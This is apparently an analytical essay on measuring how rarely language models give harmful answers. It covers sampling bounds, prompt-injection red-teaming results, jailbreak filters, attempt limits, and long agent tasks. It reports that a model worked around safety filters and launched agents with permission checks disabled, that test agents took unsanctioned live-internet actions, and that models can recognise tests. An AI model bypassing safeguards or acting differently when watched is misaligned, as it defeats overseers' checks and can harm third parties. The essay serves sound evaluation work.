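| Forecast over prompts | A rough worst case or average for many more prompts | Average error of a factor of 50 for the worst prompt in one set of tests | New prompts come from the same population, and the tail keeps its shape |

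Anyone with the model can check a Sat from the witness alone, so even a badly designed search can produce valid evidence of harm.

A claim that harm is rare covers every possible answer, including those nobody has seen. Lin and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the difficulty of proving that something does not exist in an exponentially large space. A reader therefore has to know how the tester searched for harm. Suppose a prompt has a harm probability of 1 percent. A test of 300 answers then has a 4.9 percent chance of finding no harm. If the tester runs ten such tests and publishes only the one with the fewest harmful answers, the chance that the published test shows no harm rises to about 40 percent, and its data look the same as those from an honest test.

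In principle, someone else can check a sound upper bound on the probability of a harmful answer. The tester can publish the harmless answers used to compute the bound, and the checker can add up their likelihoods. But the checker also has to confirm that all those answers are harmless, which can take almost as much work as the original search.

### The attacker chooses the prompt

An average over prompts weights each prompt x by its share w(x) of the test population:

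average harm probability = Σ_x w(x) × p(x)

No term in this sum is negative, so the average limits the harm probability of a single prompt only to

p(x) ≤ average / w(x)

If the average harm probability is limited to one in a million, a prompt that makes up one millionth of the population can still have a harm probability as high as 1. For example, one of the rewrites that Angell and colleagues tested on Llama 3.1 8B had a harm probability of 0.28. If one prompt in a million were worded like this and all the others were safe, the average would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, well below the limit. An attacker who sent only this wording would succeed after three or four attempts on average.

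Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. On a fixed collection of known attacks, the attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in only 0.3 percent of cases in coding environments. Anthropic warns that such collections can give a false sense of security. It also used Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search and training. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. A later version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

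| Model, with reasoning on | First version: successful attempts, scenarios broken | Stronger version: successful attempts, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 of 40 | 86.87%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 |

The stronger attacker raised Opus 5's rate 34-fold and Fable 5.1's about sixfold, so Opus 5 went from the lower rate to the higher. A buyer who had compared the two models using the weaker attacker would have picked Opus 5, which did worse against the stronger one.

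Anthropic replies that these tests are deliberately permissive. Gray Swan trained the attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, whereas real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking. This is a good reason not to read 56.87 percent as a forecast for ordinary use. A developer can treat an attack program as the source of prompts and estimate its success rate as precisely as the budget allows. The estimate then supports a claim about attackers who are no better than that program, but it doesn't limit how often a new attack could succeed.

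*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a single jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and that a new filter in Fable 5 blocks it "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only this known technique, not new ones. Even for this technique, if the filter let through 1 percent of attempts independently, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once.

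#### When the model recognizes a test

Test prompts can also differ from real ones in ways that the model detects. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, the model's internal state indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

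The harm probability of a fixed prompt is the same in testing and in real use, because the model computes the same probabilities for the same text, whoever sends it. The model's behavior can differ between the two only if test prompts differ from real ones. Developers can reduce that difference by testing with prompts from real conversations, including the system instructions and any documents the model had read. They still have to invent prompts for dangers that have not yet occurred.

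### Settings, weights and filters

The assumption about decoding is the easiest to guarantee on a hosted service, because the provider can fix the settings or test every setting that users may choose. Keeping the rest of the system constant is harder. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A harm probability measured on Mythos therefore may not apply to Fable.

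The coding success rates for Fable 5.1, 9.26 and 56.87 percent, describe a system that combines a filter and two models. When the cybersecurity filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and every successful attack came through that model. In the test with the first version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77 percent of the attacks on it succeeded. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 in the test with the stronger attacker, and no attack succeeded in either set. These zeros don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other requests, because the filter determined which ones it received.

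Adding a filter can make a system worse in some respects. In its behavioural audit, Anthropic rated Fable 5.1 with these replacements slightly less aligned than the model alone, because the replacement models answered some requests that Fable 5.1 would have refused.

The remedy is to test the complete service, record the version of every part, and repeat the test when any of them changes. For a filter that inspects answers, the calculation is simple:

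harm probability of the service = harm probability of the model × share of its harmful answers that the filter misses

The tester has to measure how often the filter misses harmful answers to the prompt in question. A filter that misses 1 percent of harmful answers on average may miss nearly all harmful answers to an unusual prompt, and an attacker will look for such prompts.

#### Open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run every method in the table and remove any filters applied to the model's inputs and outputs after deployment. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore argue for verifying the model itself before release. They distinguish verification from such filtering and from building safety into the model, which they say can reduce its capabilities.

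But an attacker who can remove a filter can also retrain the weights, and a few training steps were enough to undo Llama 2's refusals. A proof that the released weights rarely give harmful answers does not apply to the altered copy. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may be a stronger defence. In tests of open-weight protein models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this data filtering was effective but might not survive further training.

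An upper limit on the probability that the released weights give a harmful answer is still useful to a company that will run them unaltered. The company can recompute the limit for its own prompts instead of trusting the developer. When the concern is a determined attacker, a finding of harm is more informative than an upper limit, since it shows that the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model.

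#### Hosted services

A provider that keeps the weights private can maintain filters, watch for attacks and suspend accounts. Outsiders usually can't check its claims about rare harm, because most methods in the table need the weights or the token probabilities, and many leading services reveal neither.

The remaining option is plain sampling. Setting an upper limit of one in a million on the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt would require three million harmless answers. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, these would cost $60,000 at 500 tokens each, excluding any charge for the prompts. The provider would also have to allow three million copies of the same harmful request.

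Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models use verification internally to decide whether a version is fit to release. The public then has to trust the developer's account of a search it cannot repeat. A developer could reduce this reliance on trust by giving an outside auditor access to token probabilities and letting the auditor choose the prompts after the version is final.

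### How many attempts an attacker gets

Some developers now publish how an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. Anthropic, for example, reports the probability of success within a given number of attempts on a fixed collection of attacks, which covers 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
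| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Anthropic reports 9.2 percent after 15 attempts for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result among other companies' models. The figures for Fable 5.1 are based on five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the one-attempt rate would be about 0.02 to 0.16 percent.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that get past Astra's refusal within ten attempts could be anywhere from 8.5 to 59 percent, depending on how evenly the risk is spread over the requests.

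Real systems fall between these extremes. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, they had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. If every case had been equally vulnerable, 15 attempts would have been enough to succeed in about 95 percent of them. The percentages for 200 attempts match 11 and 8 cases out of 14, so they are rough.

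A filter's benefit can nearly disappear over many attempts. Anthropic's detectors for prompt injection cut the stronger Shade attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87 to 12.80 percent of attempts. But the attacker succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, compared with 38 without the detectors.

Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get so many attempts, because repetition raises the chance of detection. A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads the provider to close the account with probability d. The chance of success before closure is

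p / (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has probability p = 0.001 of producing a harmful answer and probability d = 0.05 of getting the account banned, an attacker with one account has about a 2 percent chance of success before the ban, whereas an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. With 100 accounts, the chance of at least one success is 86 percent. Attempts must therefore be limited per attacker, which is much harder to enforce than a limit per account. When the model's weights are open, an attacker can make unlimited attempts.

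### Long conversations and agent tasks

In a conversation, everything written so far is part of the prompt for the next answer. Each turn therefore has its own harm probability. If h_t is the probability of a harmful answer at turn t when all earlier answers were harmless, then

Pr(harm within T turns) = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

Even if every h_t were 0.001, a 50-turn conversation would have a 4.9 percent chance of containing a harmful answer. A user who steers the conversation can make the later probabilities much higher than the first, so a test of opening requests gives no upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer in the whole conversation.

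In Anthropic's election-related tests without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67 percent of single harmful requests but handled only 90 percent of longer adversarial conversations appropriately. The two tests use different prompts and scoring, so length may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, but this doesn't show whether Astra is as safe in long interactions as in short ones.

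Agents are harder to assess because they act on their surroundings and one task can involve hundreds of model outputs. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety filters or launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. If the rate were 0.01 percent and the cases were independent, about 2 percent of tasks with 200 outputs would contain at least one.

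AISI encountered a more serious case in July 2026. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. Some targeted real people and organisations, although AISI knows of no resulting harm. If no attempt contained more than one instance, 16 percent of the attempts were affected. As AISI's *Incident Report* explains, the tests gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters, so this rate does not apply to ordinary users. The same model's refusals in a chat would not show that it is safe in such tasks, either.

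Testers can treat a whole task as one trial and ask whether any harmful action occurred in it. Plain sampling still works, but each trial takes a lot of compute. If AISI had seen no incident in its 122 attempts, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the incident rate would still have been 2.4 percent per attempt.

Importance sampling can in principle extend to such tasks. The probability of a complete run is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the environment's responses, such as the contents of a web page. If the tested model and the proposal work in the same environment, the environment's part cancels in the weight:

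weight = Π P(token) / Π Q(token), over all the tokens the agent writes

However, these weights become extremely uneven in long tasks. Sound bounds are even harder to compute, because the program would need the probability of every possible response from the environment, or an environment that always responds the same way.

### How severe the harm is

The acceptable probability depends on how many incidents a provider is willing to tolerate:

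limit = tolerated incidents per year / relevant requests per year

Suppose a service receives 10 million relevant requests a year. If the provider tolerates 1,000 insulting answers a year, the limit for insults is one in 10,000. If it tolerates one answer in ten years that helps someone make a weapon, the limit for such answers is one in 100 million. To show by plain sampling that the model meets the weapons limit, a tester would need about 300 million answers, all of them harmless.

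If a judge returns 1 for both kinds of harm, testers can't use its estimate to check both limits. A harm probability of 0.00005 would look acceptable if it came from insults, but would be 5,000 times too high if it came from help with weapons. Testers can use a separate judge and limit for each kind of harm, or read the harmful answers they find. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent without additional safeguards, it manually checked the successful attacks and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

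Even then, the provider needs some basis for the number of incidents it tolerates. Wadhwa and colleagues chose a limit of 10 percent for their experiments, and Lin and colleagues suggest one in a million as an example, but neither group derived its limit from the damage an answer could do.

Anthropic's safety policy judges severity by what a model enables people to do. A model reaches CB-1, the policy's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Neither threshold specifies how often the model may give such help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but complains that it is unclear what test result would have met the threshold.

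A complete assessment needs both the probability of a harmful answer and the damage such an answer can do. If a new model gives harmful answers as often as the old one, but those answers are now good enough to replace an expert, each one can do more damage. The provider would then have to lower the limit on the harm probability, and a system that passed last year could fail even though it is no more likely to comply.
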